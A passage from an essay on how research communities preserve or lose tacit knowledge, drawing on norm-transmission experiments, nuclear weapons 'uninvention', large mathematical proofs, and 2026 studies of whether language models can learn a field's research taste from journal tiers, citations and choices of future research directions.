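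MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the standard planted in the earlier experiment had been too far-fetched to last. Only about 2.5 per cent of uninfluenced guesses fell outside the range from 1 to 7 inches, and the confederates in that experiment had varied their guesses by just one inch. In the mid-1970s, MacNeil and Sherif repeated the experiment with teenage boys in groups of four. Their confederates guessed around 12 inches in some groups and around 18 in others, and varied their guesses as much as uninfluenced people do. Groups without confederates mostly settled on about 4.5 inches.

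| Generation after the last confederate left | 12-inch standard: median guess | Guesses still in the planted range | 18-inch standard: median guess | Guesses still in the planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 91% | 16.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 83% | 12.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 72% | 7.7 | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 37% | 6.5 | 1% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 27% | 6.0 | 2% |

A short calculation puts the two declines on the same scale. Let g₁ be the gap between the median guess and 4.5 inches in the first generation without confederates, and gₙ the gap in generation n. If every generation kept the same fraction f of the gap, then

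gₙ = g₁ fⁿ⁻¹

Over the eight generations, the 12-inch groups kept about 89 per cent of the gap each generation and the 18-inch groups kept about 74 per cent. At those rates, the gap halves in about six generations for the moderate 12-inch standard and in a little over two for the extreme 18-inch one. These rates are rough because the decline was uneven and MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups of each kind.

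If the longest-serving member left each time, the fourth generation was the first in which nobody had sat with a confederate. Every member had learned the standard second-hand, yet in the 12-inch groups, 72 per cent of guesses still fell in the planted range. So a standard can survive the loss of everyone who knew its originators, as long as the newcomers' own experience doesn't conflict with it too strongly.

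MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment in which Weick and Gilfillan gave groups of three a procedure for making their separately chosen numbers add up to a target. Groups given a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups given an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, although other procedures would have worked just as well.

Recruits to a research group also feel such a pull, from the habits of the wider field and from the effort the work takes. If the lie-detector group insists on ten repeat runs while everyone else reports three, each recruit has a reason to do slightly fewer than her teachers did. But unlike the people watching the light, who never found out that they were wrong, a researcher who does too few runs may publish a result that turns out to be wrong, and so learn why her predecessors wanted ten.

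When old and new members overlap, the old members can explain their choices as well as demonstrate them. An experiment by Schotter and Sopher, described by Mesoudi and Whiten, suggests that this matters. Successive pairs of players played a game in which the two players earned nothing unless they chose the same one of two options, and each earned more from a different option. Some pairs received advice from their predecessors about what to choose and why, and they developed conventions that stayed stable for long periods. Others saw only a complete record of what earlier pairs had chosen and earned, which resembles a file of decision traces, and their choices kept fluctuating.

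Newcomers can also change what they inherit without meaning to. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* presents evidence that new norms can emerge as people pass short stories about imaginary creatures along a chain. One story began with a plain warning that certain berries were poisonous to some of the creatures. Advice in a research group could change in a similar way. "We did ten runs because that test set was noisy" might become "we always do ten runs", and later recruits would follow this as a rule even though nobody had set it.

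Work sometimes improves as members are replaced. In experiments by Caldwell and Millen that Mesoudi and Whiten review, later members of replacement groups built paper aeroplanes that flew further and spaghetti towers that stood taller. Mesoudi and Whiten caution that one person might have improved as much with the same amount of practice, which the experiment did not test. But builders can measure a tower, so they have a reason to keep a good idea whoever had it. The remaining member of the five-person alignment group could likewise pass on his checks for misleading reasoning, if he had some way to tell which ones worked.

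### Weapons designers and their documents

By the 1980s, American nuclear weapons designers had far more written down than any alignment group is likely to leave, including decades of test results and computer programs of up to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, still argue that people could lose the ability to design such weapons. If design stopped and the last designers trained no successors, anyone who wanted to design the weapons again would have to repeat part of the original invention. They call this loss uninvention and say it would be a matter of degree.

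MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American nuclear weapons design laboratories. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports that the designers believed no computer program captured all the relevant physics, so somebody had to know which predictions to trust. They considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the explosive yield "pretty good". Designers also judged whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered, and at Livermore they dealt with 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

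New designers learned by working with senior ones. Interviewees thought a recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the job. One said the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Other designers reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, so recruits also learned what their seniors would criticize. MacKenzie calls this judgement communal, though Turner's account would explain it equally well.

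The designers were describing their own importance at a time when many of them wanted to prevent a ban on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and look for further evidence in countries that tried to copy the first American bombs.

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviets, gave them a detailed description and diagram of the bomb, but no one who had worked on the American project joined the Soviet one. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, later said that his colleagues still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. An official asked why he needed 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

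The documents still saved the Soviet team some work by giving Khariton's scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The explosions of 1945 had also shown every government that an atomic bomb could be built. The Soviet scientists learned from the documents which approach deserved their effort, which is part of research judgement, but they had to rebuild the practical skill themselves. The newcomer with the lie detector has the opposite problem, because she can rerun the code but doesn't know whether the project is worth her time.

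Livermore's early failures do not clearly show that new staff need experienced colleagues as well as documents. When the laboratory opened in 1952, staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were two embarrassing failures and a disappointment, and its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos in the first two tests, so an untried idea may explain those failures just as well as a lack of experienced colleagues does.

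The strongest evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis is that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie concedes that this counts against the view that designers' knowledge is highly local. The British case also fits their thesis poorly. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain, like the Soviet Union, set out to copy the American bomb, yet Britain took five years and the Soviets took four. MacKenzie warns against comparing such figures, because the countries differed in urgency and resources, and nearly all of them had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the bomb. His warning makes the British example weak evidence against the thesis, but it also makes the Soviets' four years weak evidence of how much of the delay came from missing tacit knowledge.

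MacKenzie and Spinardi's critics can also point to the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to see whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified information alone. They did, without the years of apprenticeship that the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought necessary. But when the three wanted to know how a test would turn out, they sent a request to experienced designers, who answered it. Unlike a reader of an archive, they got replies about their own ideas and were confident that the replies came from experts.

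In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for general readers, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that somebody willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is more persuasive for the advanced weapons that their interviewees designed, which had little margin for error. Iraq's programme before 1991 is an intermediate case. It bought equipment and computer programs and searched the literature thoroughly, but MacKenzie reports that a shortage of skilled people held it back. The shortage was not its only problem, since an Israeli air raid had destroyed its main reactor in 1981.

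The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and then had to preserve its weapon designers' judgement without letting anyone practise through such tests. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described archivists at Los Alamos collecting drawings, manufacturing records and test data to record why the weapons were built as they were. Retired designers returned for videotaped interviews about details missing from the blueprints.

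Los Alamos also brought old and new designers together. According to an account shared by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, the laboratory brought back a man who had led its weapons-design group from 1978 to 1981. At 67, he was lecturing on a new three-year course and writing one of its textbooks. The course admitted about a dozen people every two years. One designer at the laboratory complained that nobody had updated the drawings designers worked with, so even a secret, well-funded archive had gone out of date.

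Interviews and lectures can't replace weapons tests. Gusterson (2005) describes scientists learning to maintain weapons they could not explode and trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets. Even a new epoxy in an old weapon could alarm a design team. A trainee might adopt her teacher's opinion about the epoxy and never learn whether it was right. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they judge methods for systems that don't exist yet.

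*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and meanings. That seems the safest way to apply the thesis to disarmament. Losing experienced people seems to have made revivals slower and more expensive, but the programmes that had time, money and a way to test their work usually developed judgement of their own.

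### A proof in several hundred papers

Mathematicians publish their reasoning in full, so they might seem less vulnerable when members leave. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem about symmetry. A group is a collection of objects with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups don't break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers don't break down into smaller factors. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups.

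Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, describes how more than a hundred mathematicians worked on the proof for over thirty years before the project's leaders declared it complete in 1981. The proof filled between 5,000 and 10,000 pages across 300 to 500 articles. Steingart stresses how much the work depended on meeting face to face. The mathematicians passed techniques to one another in person, and the articles often served as a kind of shorthand for arguments they had already settled in conversation.

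By the 1980s, the community was shrinking and aging. The articles remained in libraries, but an outsider would not have known which ones she needed or how they fitted together, so the proof could have become unusable without a single page being lost. Steingart, borrowing MacKenzie and Spinardi's word, says the proof was at risk of uninvention.

Part of the proof was also missing. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on the quasithin groups, an important family of cases, but never finished or published it. Specialists still treated the theorem as proved. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually closed the gap with a new argument of more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004. The theorem was true, but the specialists had been wrong to consider it already proved. Someone who had only the articles and trusted the 1981 announcement would have shared the specialists' confidence without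 knowing where it was least justified.

Several of the original mathematicians set out to write a second, more unified version of the proof. Daniel Gorenstein, who had directed much of the first effort, began it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared, and the others carried on. Thomas's *Rewriting the enormous theorem* describes the work when Solomon and his colleagues were partway through. They knew which old arguments to combine, and which had seemed necessary only because another result had not yet been proved.

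They also needed younger readers. Scientific American reported in 2015 that Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, was one of the few younger researchers who had studied the theorem in depth. She said that without knowing every object on the list, "it's just a bunch of symbols". She later became a co-author of the series, so she could ask Lyons and Solomon about anything unclear in the old articles, and they could learn from her questions what an outsider didn't understand.

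The second version of the proof puts much of what the community knows about it in one place, but it may not preserve the taste that led the group to the theorem. A reader can learn why a case needs a separate argument without learning how anybody guessed, years before a proof existed, that the case would be manageable. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use the classification to argue that an account of mathematical knowledge has to include its social side. The quasithin gap partly supports this, because for two decades most mathematicians relied on what specialists said about the proof. However, different specialists could each have vouched for a part of it.

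### The disc embedding theorem

Topologists nearly lost a shorter proof of the disc embedding theorem, which Michael Freedman proved in 1981. The theorem gives conditions under which a disc can be placed inside a four-dimensional space without crossing itself. It implies the four-dimensional case of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about how to recognise a sphere. Freedman published his proof in 1982, and he and Frank Quinn included a revised version in their 1990 book.

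Few people could follow either text from beginning to end. The proof relies on decomposition space theory, a branch of topology that had gone out of fashion, so students no longer learned the methods Freedman could assume his first readers knew. Kevin Hartnett's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) described the argument as close to being lost. Topologists continued to state and apply the theorem, though most could not have checked its proof.

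In early 2013, Freedman lectured on his proof in Santa Barbara while an audience followed at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. Peter Teichner, one of the institute's directors, had written papers with Freedman and knew the subject well. Notes from the lectures gradually became a book, *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021), edited by Stefan Behrens, Boldizsár Kalmár, Min Hoon Kim, Mark Powell and Arunima Ray. The editors were young enough to have learned the proof decades after Freedman found it.

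Freedman explained his own proof to the younger mathematicians, so their book doesn't show that mathematicians can restore a proof from documents alone. But the lectures weren't enough. The book took another eight years, includes many details that earlier accounts lacked, and teaches decomposition space theory from the start. The overlap between generations helped because Freedman could explain why an argument should work, and the younger mathematicians were better placed to notice which steps a modern reader couldn't fill in.

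A future topologist will need Freedman much less than the editors did, at least to check the proof. She may still want to know why he spent years on an approach that many others would have abandoned, and a complete proof need not explain this. The book does include open problems that its contributors would like somebody to solve next, but Freedman might have chosen different ones in 1981.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

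The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, is a recent case from alignment. For about a decade it supported research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent should reason and decide, including when it has to reason about itself. The researchers published papers and argued at length on public forums. But in 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep much of its new research private by default, so outsiders can't tell how complete the public record is.

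In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that the organisation would now put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI and its agent foundations team separated later in 2024.

The statement gives future readers the reason the work stopped, which a closed project's repository usually lacks. The reason was the time available, not a flaw in the mathematics. Somebody who expected powerful AI to arrive later than MIRI's leaders did could disagree with their decision and still trust the team's results. But that reader would not learn from the statement which of the team's unfinished problems were the most promising, because an organisation can settle its budget without ranking them.

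Former members continued some of the work elsewhere. Abram Demski looked for collaborators through AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a researcher's project for a few months. He proposed to study when one agent can trust another, or its own later self. Scott Garrabrant had developed a theory called finite factored sets while at MIRI. At the end of 2024, he and another former team member, Sam Eisenstat, published *Factored space models* with four co-authors from outside the team, who helped extend the theory.

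So after the programme ended, new people could still put questions to Demski or Garrabrant and have their mistakes corrected, as the recruits in the five-person example can with the remaining member. The researchers lost a common employer and regular criticism from all the others. If their standards now drift apart, the first signs may be small, like guesses about the light that fall by half an inch at a time. Their announcements can't settle whether this is happening, because people tend to announce what they have continued, and nobody would announce a project that everybody had quietly dropped.

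### A theory that survived on paper

All these revivals involved somebody who knew the earlier work or could test the newcomers' ideas. The best example of a revival from texts alone is the older case of Évariste Galois, who died after a duel in May 1832, at 20. He had studied how the solutions of an equation can change places, and from this discovered how to tell whether they can be written using only arithmetic and roots. The French Academy's referees had rejected his main paper the year before because they found it unclear. He had no students, and no colleague had worked on the theory with him.

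Galois's brother and his friend Auguste Chevalier copied out his manuscripts. About ten years later, the mathematician Joseph Liouville studied them, told the Academy in 1843 that the central result was correct, and published them in 1846. Neither Liouville nor the mathematicians who took up the theory after him had been able to question Galois.

Liouville and his readers had, however, learned from the same tradition as Galois, that of Joseph-Louis Lagrange. In Thomas's article on the classification, Solomon traces the first implicit use of groups to Lagrange, who was looking for formulae to solve equations in about 1770. In Collins's terms, Galois was a group of one within a much larger group that was still active. A mathematician could also check each step of a proof without knowing what its author would have said about it, whereas the newcomer with the lie detector has no comparable way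 to check her opinion of planted lies.

Galois's readers recovered his results and then used them for their own purposes. Richard Dedekind, lecturing at Göttingen in the 1850s, moved towards a theory of the number systems that contain the solutions of equations. Camille Jordan's 1870 treatise made groups of permutations a subject in themselves. Both men read the same few dozen pages but differed about what was most important in them, and neither could claim Galois's authority for his choice.

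On the night before the duel, Galois tried to tell Chevalier what he thought should come next. He wrote that he had lately been thinking mainly about how to apply a "theory of ambiguity" to transcendental analysis, but that he had no time left and his ideas on this immense subject were not yet well developed. Mathematicians have since suggested several theories he might have had in mind, some of them very fruitful, but nobody can tell which of them he would have recognised.

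## Can a model learn a community's standards from its past decisions?

Galois left too little for anyone to work out which later theory he had in mind, but a large research community leaves a record of many decisions. Journals accept or reject papers, and researchers choose which ones to cite. If a language model could predict these decision traces for papers it had never seen, it might acquire the community's standards without anyone having to put them into words. The newcomer with the lie detector could then train a model on the old group's decisions and use it to assess her 97 per cent.

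In 2026, several teams tried to teach models the standards of whole academic fields from their past decisions. The results were better than a sceptic about tacit knowledge might expect, but they depended on thousands of examples, and a small group makes far fewer decisions.

### The conversations that models miss

Collins and Thorne doubt that models can acquire expert judgement from a community's past decisions. When gravitational-wave physicists ignored a fringe paper, they relied on standards they had mostly picked up by talking, in small groups of experts who trusted one another and controlled who could join. Language models learn mainly from written text. Researchers most need judgement when an idea is new, but hardly anybody has written about it then, so a model has the least text to learn from. By the time there is a literature, the experts have already done much of the arguing.

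Collins and Thorne think that models seem to get smarter largely because people keep writing down more of what they understand. Their main example is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch, which would raise the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In 2023, Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne suspect that this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

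A new variant of the Monty Hall problem, tried in April 2025, has survivors play the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models tested advised switching to get the car, while all ten people whose answers were analysed considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

This striking contrast comes from an informal comparison. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave an answer without an explanation. They had also just explained the original puzzle to the human participants, which may have made them look harder for a catch. They predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have discussed it. Either later success or later failure on that version would therefore fit their account, and only results from a steady supply of new puzzles could count against it.

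Their argument is less discouraging for a small group's archive than for the published literature, because they treat emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation when the writers already know one another face to face. By that definition, the alignment group's chat messages and meeting transcripts record some of the talk that models usually lack.

They also concede that a model might one day join an expert community and learn from its speech, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They expect that something would still be missing, because Collins lacked it too. He understood the specialty well but had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

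Collins and Thorne say that exposure to speech must be structured. A physicist learns general physics, then a specialty, then the habits of a particular group, and at each stage other people guide her to the sources worth trusting. Models are trained on text with much less attention to these boundaries. Collins and Thorne think adding huge amounts of uncontrolled speech would be dangerous, because science depends on experts deciding who takes part in the conversation.

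A closed group's archive consists mostly of the members' own words, so it already has a boundary. Someone could also imitate an apprenticeship by training a model first on general machine learning, then on alignment research, and finally on the group's files in date order. But the files would still contain no corrections of the model's own mistakes.

Collins and Thorne also concede that a model might "stumble on" criteria similar to the physicists' just by analysing written sources. This is the easiest of their concessions to test. They object that physicists would not accept a statistical measure as a substitute for understanding what is relevant, because it would exclude every radical idea from the outset. One physicist who ignored the fringe paper mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". This objection is a reason to be careful about relying on such a model, but it does not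 show how often the model's verdicts would match the community's.

### Predicting a journal's tier

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this using journals. With the help of specialists, they sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They had a language model condense each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results and the names of the authors and journal. The task was to read a pitch and name the tier of the journal that had published the article. Each test contained equal numbers from all four tiers, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

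They fine-tuned several fairly small models separately for each field. Each training example paired a pitch with one word naming its tier, with no explanation. The test articles all came out after June 2025, and none appeared in the training examples. The best model in each field scored between 55.0 per cent, in public administration, and 85.5 per cent, in psychology. The same models had scored close to chance before fine-tuning. Two much more capable models without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 34.3 and 30.9 per cent across the eight fields.

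In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, and tested a larger set of leading models.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, on average | 31.7% |
| Experts, on average | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
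| Junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority-vote figures leave out ties, so the expert vote covers only 89 of the 120 pitches. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings. But a larger panel of experts might not have closed the gap, since the junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch and their majority vote did no better.

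The fine-tuned models' confidence also gave some indication of when their answers were right. Gong and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to its answer. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, they were right 94.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight fields. The human experts' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. A model whose confidence showed which answers were little better than guesses would be more useful to the newcomer than one that was right slightly more often.

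Gong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recovered collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. To support this, they compare fine-tuning on labelled examples with rewarding models for reasoning in words before naming a tier. In management, the reasoning method reached 40.3 per cent, while models that learned directly from labelled examples reached 55.0 to 59.2 per cent. The gap would make sense if editors' standards were hard to express as reasons. But the reasoning experiment used different versions of the models and only one way of rewarding them, so another method might have worked better.

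Turner could also accept the result without believing in any collective object. He thinks people form habits from feedback on particular cases, and several thousand labelled pitches are a lot of feedback. The model could then match the field's verdicts while relying on cues that no editor uses.

### Prestige, subject matter and short pitches

A journal's tier is partly a measure of prestige. A famous journal may publish a modest idea because the study was done extremely well, and one reviewer's dislike can send a promising idea to an obscure journal. Gong and colleagues accept this and describe tier as a proxy for the field's evaluation, not a measure of merit. Tier can still help a model learn a community's standards, because those standards include whatever its editors reward, even when their preferences aren't sensible.

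A more serious possibility is that the models predict tiers by recognising which subjects appear in which journals, without assessing the ideas at all. Gong and colleagues say that the lowest tier includes specialised journals and ones that fit the field poorly, and that the sociology list contained some tourism and hospitality journals. If most of those journals were in the lowest tier, a model could predict the tier of a pitch about hotel guests from its subject alone.

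Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, the models would have beaten chance before fine-tuning. That does not follow, because a model could detect a cue before fine-tuning and learn only from fine-tuning which tier the cue goes with. In another part of the study, frontier models given a prompt that listed journals often matched the topic and style of a pitch to a type of journal, so Gong and colleagues left those results out of the main comparison. A fine-tuned model could be doing the same matching without showing it in its output.

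Cutting the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words lowered the score of a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, so it did not depend heavily on the detail or phrasing of the longer pitches. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, dropped from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. However, a short pitch still reveals its subject. Holding back entire journals would be more informative, since the training and test articles in management came from the same 19 journals. Comparing pitches on the same subject from different tiers would also be more informative.

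The comparison with human experts also reflects less badly on the experts than the 17.6-point gap suggests. Editors normally read whole manuscripts, but here they saw only a paragraph. Gong and colleagues say they removed the methods from the pitches, although two of the pitches they print still describe the study design. One describes an experiment that compared job applicants who listed video games on their résumés with applicants who listed volleyball. Even so, the experts could not examine the data or see how well the authors had argued their case.

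The survey also asked the experts how good each idea was, but Gong and colleagues marked their answers against the tier of the journal that had published it. An editor who rated an idea as dull was therefore marked wrong if it had appeared in a leading journal. A typical expert finished eight pitches in about 15 minutes. The models had trained on 4,479 labelled management pitches, while the experts had no comparable practice. So a fine-tuned model can predict journal tiers from short pitches better than hurried editors can, but it might be much worse than they are at judging a complete piece of research.

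The frontier models did badly partly because they tended not to use all four tiers. Six of the 11 put no management pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier. Gong and colleagues also ran a test in which models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 78.7 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0 per cent before fine-tuning and 84.3 per cent after.

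The frontier models could therefore already judge fairly well which pitch was better by the field's standards. Much of what they lacked was knowledge of where the field drew the lines between tiers. The human experts had a similar difficulty. They agreed moderately on the order of the pitches, but their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (kappa = 0.047). This bears on Collins's example of the baker, who must judge how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable. In management, labelled examples taught models much about where such a line lay, but only for the kind of article they had trained on.

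A community's standards change over time. Gong and colleagues trained another model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and gave it the same recent test. It scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same type of model trained on newer articles, and it called too many pitches exceptional. Its smaller training set of 3,368 examples may explain part of the difference. But a model trained on a closed group's decisions would have the same weakness, because it would keep applying the standards of the years in the archive. A historian may want that, but the newcomer would prefer to know how the group would have adjusted its standards for better models.

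The standards the models learned were also largely specific to the field that supplied the examples. Gong and colleagues trained four models on management and tested them on the other seven fields, where the best averaged 37.9 per cent and the others about 33. A small group therefore has reason to doubt that a model trained on a larger field's verdicts would share the group's own standards.

### Citations as a verdict

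In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a measure of the community's judgement. From 2.1 million papers in computer science, mathematics, physics and other subjects, they made 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They rewarded models for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. In tests, a model had to pick the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

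Training raised the best model's score from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without this training, too small a difference to show which is better on a test of that size. In computer science, GPT-5.4 did slightly better, with 87.5 per cent against the trained model's 83.5. Since alignment research belongs mostly to computer science, the newcomer might gain little from citation training that she could not get from a strong general model.

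Famous authors attract citations, so a model trained on citations might learn to recognise their work. Tong and colleagues checked this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same university researcher. Training still improved accuracy by at least eight points in the two models they examined. Training only on citations also improved their best model's accuracy at telling which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had received higher review scores, from 76.8 to 88.5 per cent.

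So models can learn something from citations that carries over to reviewers' opinions. It may not be taste, because a model that learned from citations might favour the popular but obvious work that some natural language processing researchers gave low status. Tong and colleagues also chose pairs with a clear difference in citations, so their results provide little evidence about close calls, which are what groups mostly argue about.

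Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas that the first would rate highly. A majority of three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. They acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models as judges and did not carry out any of the ideas. Training a model to score well with a judge tends to reveal the judge's weaknesses, which other language models may share.

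### Proposing research is harder than judging it

A group's members also use their judgement to decide what to do next, and models seem further from matching people there. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with papers that people published in 2026 in the same four areas of computer science. The models wrote their proposals after searching a collection of those areas' literature up to the end of 2025.

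The researchers compared the papers and proposals by the works they cited and by their ideas. To compare ideas, they split each document into its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another language model judged which parts matched, and rarer matches counted for more. To find out how much agreement to expect, the researchers also compared the human papers with one another. In the literature on automated research, the human papers scored only 10.5 per cent against each other on ideas, since scientists mostly avoid repeating each other's work. Without an assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout scored 4.8 per cent against the human papers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.7 per cent.

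Across all the areas, the models averaged about 26 per cent of the human level for citations and 18 per cent for ideas. They matched the scientists' problems and motives much more often than their methods. For example, one 2026 paper on predictive models that have to cope with a changing environment kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of extra weights as new data came in. One proposal started from the same problem but left the model entirely unchanged and had it look up stored observations.

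These percentages exaggerate the gap in some respects, because the scientists knew about results from 2026 that the frozen literature lacked, and none of the six models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A proposal can also be good even if it differs from everything people did in 2026, so Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 192 papers and proposals without knowing their source. On average, the reviewers rated the human papers 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47, so most were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked.

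Llama 4 Scout, however, matched more human ideas than any other model and received the lowest ratings, so resembling a community's work is evidently not the same as doing good work. The experiment also did not test training on decisions, because the models read what the community had published but nobody fine-tuned them on what it had accepted or dropped. The models' weakness on methods is roughly what Collins and Thorne would expect if researchers work out their methods in conversation before writing about them, but it might equally reflect limited technical ability.

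### One team's next step

Predicting a particular team's next move is closer to the newcomer's problem. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, wrote 80 questions based on 19 recent machine learning papers. Each question described a project's aim and its results so far, and offered two possible next steps. One step came from the paper's own recommendations, and the other came from a similar paper, after a check that it made sense for the project.

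Eight models answered every question twice, once with the options in each order. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' suggestion both times on 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They chose the alternative both times on 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. The authors' suggestion was usually worded more like the project description than the alternative was, so a program that always picked the closer wording would have matched the authors 80 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models.

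Trehan and Chopra also asked the models to predict what the researchers themselves would choose in cases where the models had consistently preferred the alternative. The models mostly gave the same answer as before, so they may have been unable to tell the researchers' preferences from their own, at least from one page about one project. In a small pilot, ten people picked the researchers' suggestion in 61.1 per cent of 95 choices. They saw each question in only one order, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and their result can't be compared directly with the models' scores.

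Matching the future work that authors suggest is also an imperfect test of taste, because researchers often suggest work they don't intend to do. A record of what the team did next and what it turned down would be better evidence, but for most teams only the members have one.

One person's taste is not obviously easier to learn than a group's. A single researcher may be more consistent than six people who disagree, but she makes fewer decisions. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of individual researchers' verdicts, the results were mixed, and there were too few comparisons to prove much. It can also be hard to separate a group's taste from one member's in the group's archive. If Grace made most of the recorded decisions, a model trained on them would learn Grace's taste, and it might be least reliable on the questions she used to leave to Tobias.

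### Sixty decisions

Gong and colleagues had between 2,094 and 5,593 training examples for each field, and Tong and colleagues had over 700,000. A group of six might record 60 decisions in four years about whether to continue a line of work. Gong and colleagues spent about ten dollars training one of the smaller models for a whole field, so fine-tuning on 60 examples would be cheap, but it would be difficult to find out whether the fine-tuning had worked.

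Suppose somebody trains a model on the group's messages but keeps all 60 decisions aside for a test. The model agrees with the group on 42 of them, or 70 per cent. If the decisions are independent, a 95 per cent interval extends on either side of that figure by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) ≈ 0.116

where p is the observed agreement and n is the number of decisions. That is about 12 percentage points each way, so the model's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anything from 58 to 82 per cent. At the bottom of that range it would be little better than a coin toss between continuing and stopping. At the top, it would be about as good as the estimate that Baig and colleagues give for agreement between alignment researchers on clear-cut preferences.

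| Decisions in the test | 95% interval around 70% agreement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% to 90% |
| 60 | 58% to 82% |
| 240 | 64% to 76% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

The group needs four times as many decisions to halve the width of the interval. It also cannot fairly test a model on decisions used to train it. If it trains on 40 decisions and tests on 20, the interval becomes so wide that the test is nearly useless. A common solution is to train on 59 decisions, test on the one left out, and repeat the process 60 times. This makes better use of a small archive, but each decision must then come with only the information the group had at the time. If the transcript of a later meeting mentions that the detector was abandoned, a model given that transcript can predict the decision without any judgement.

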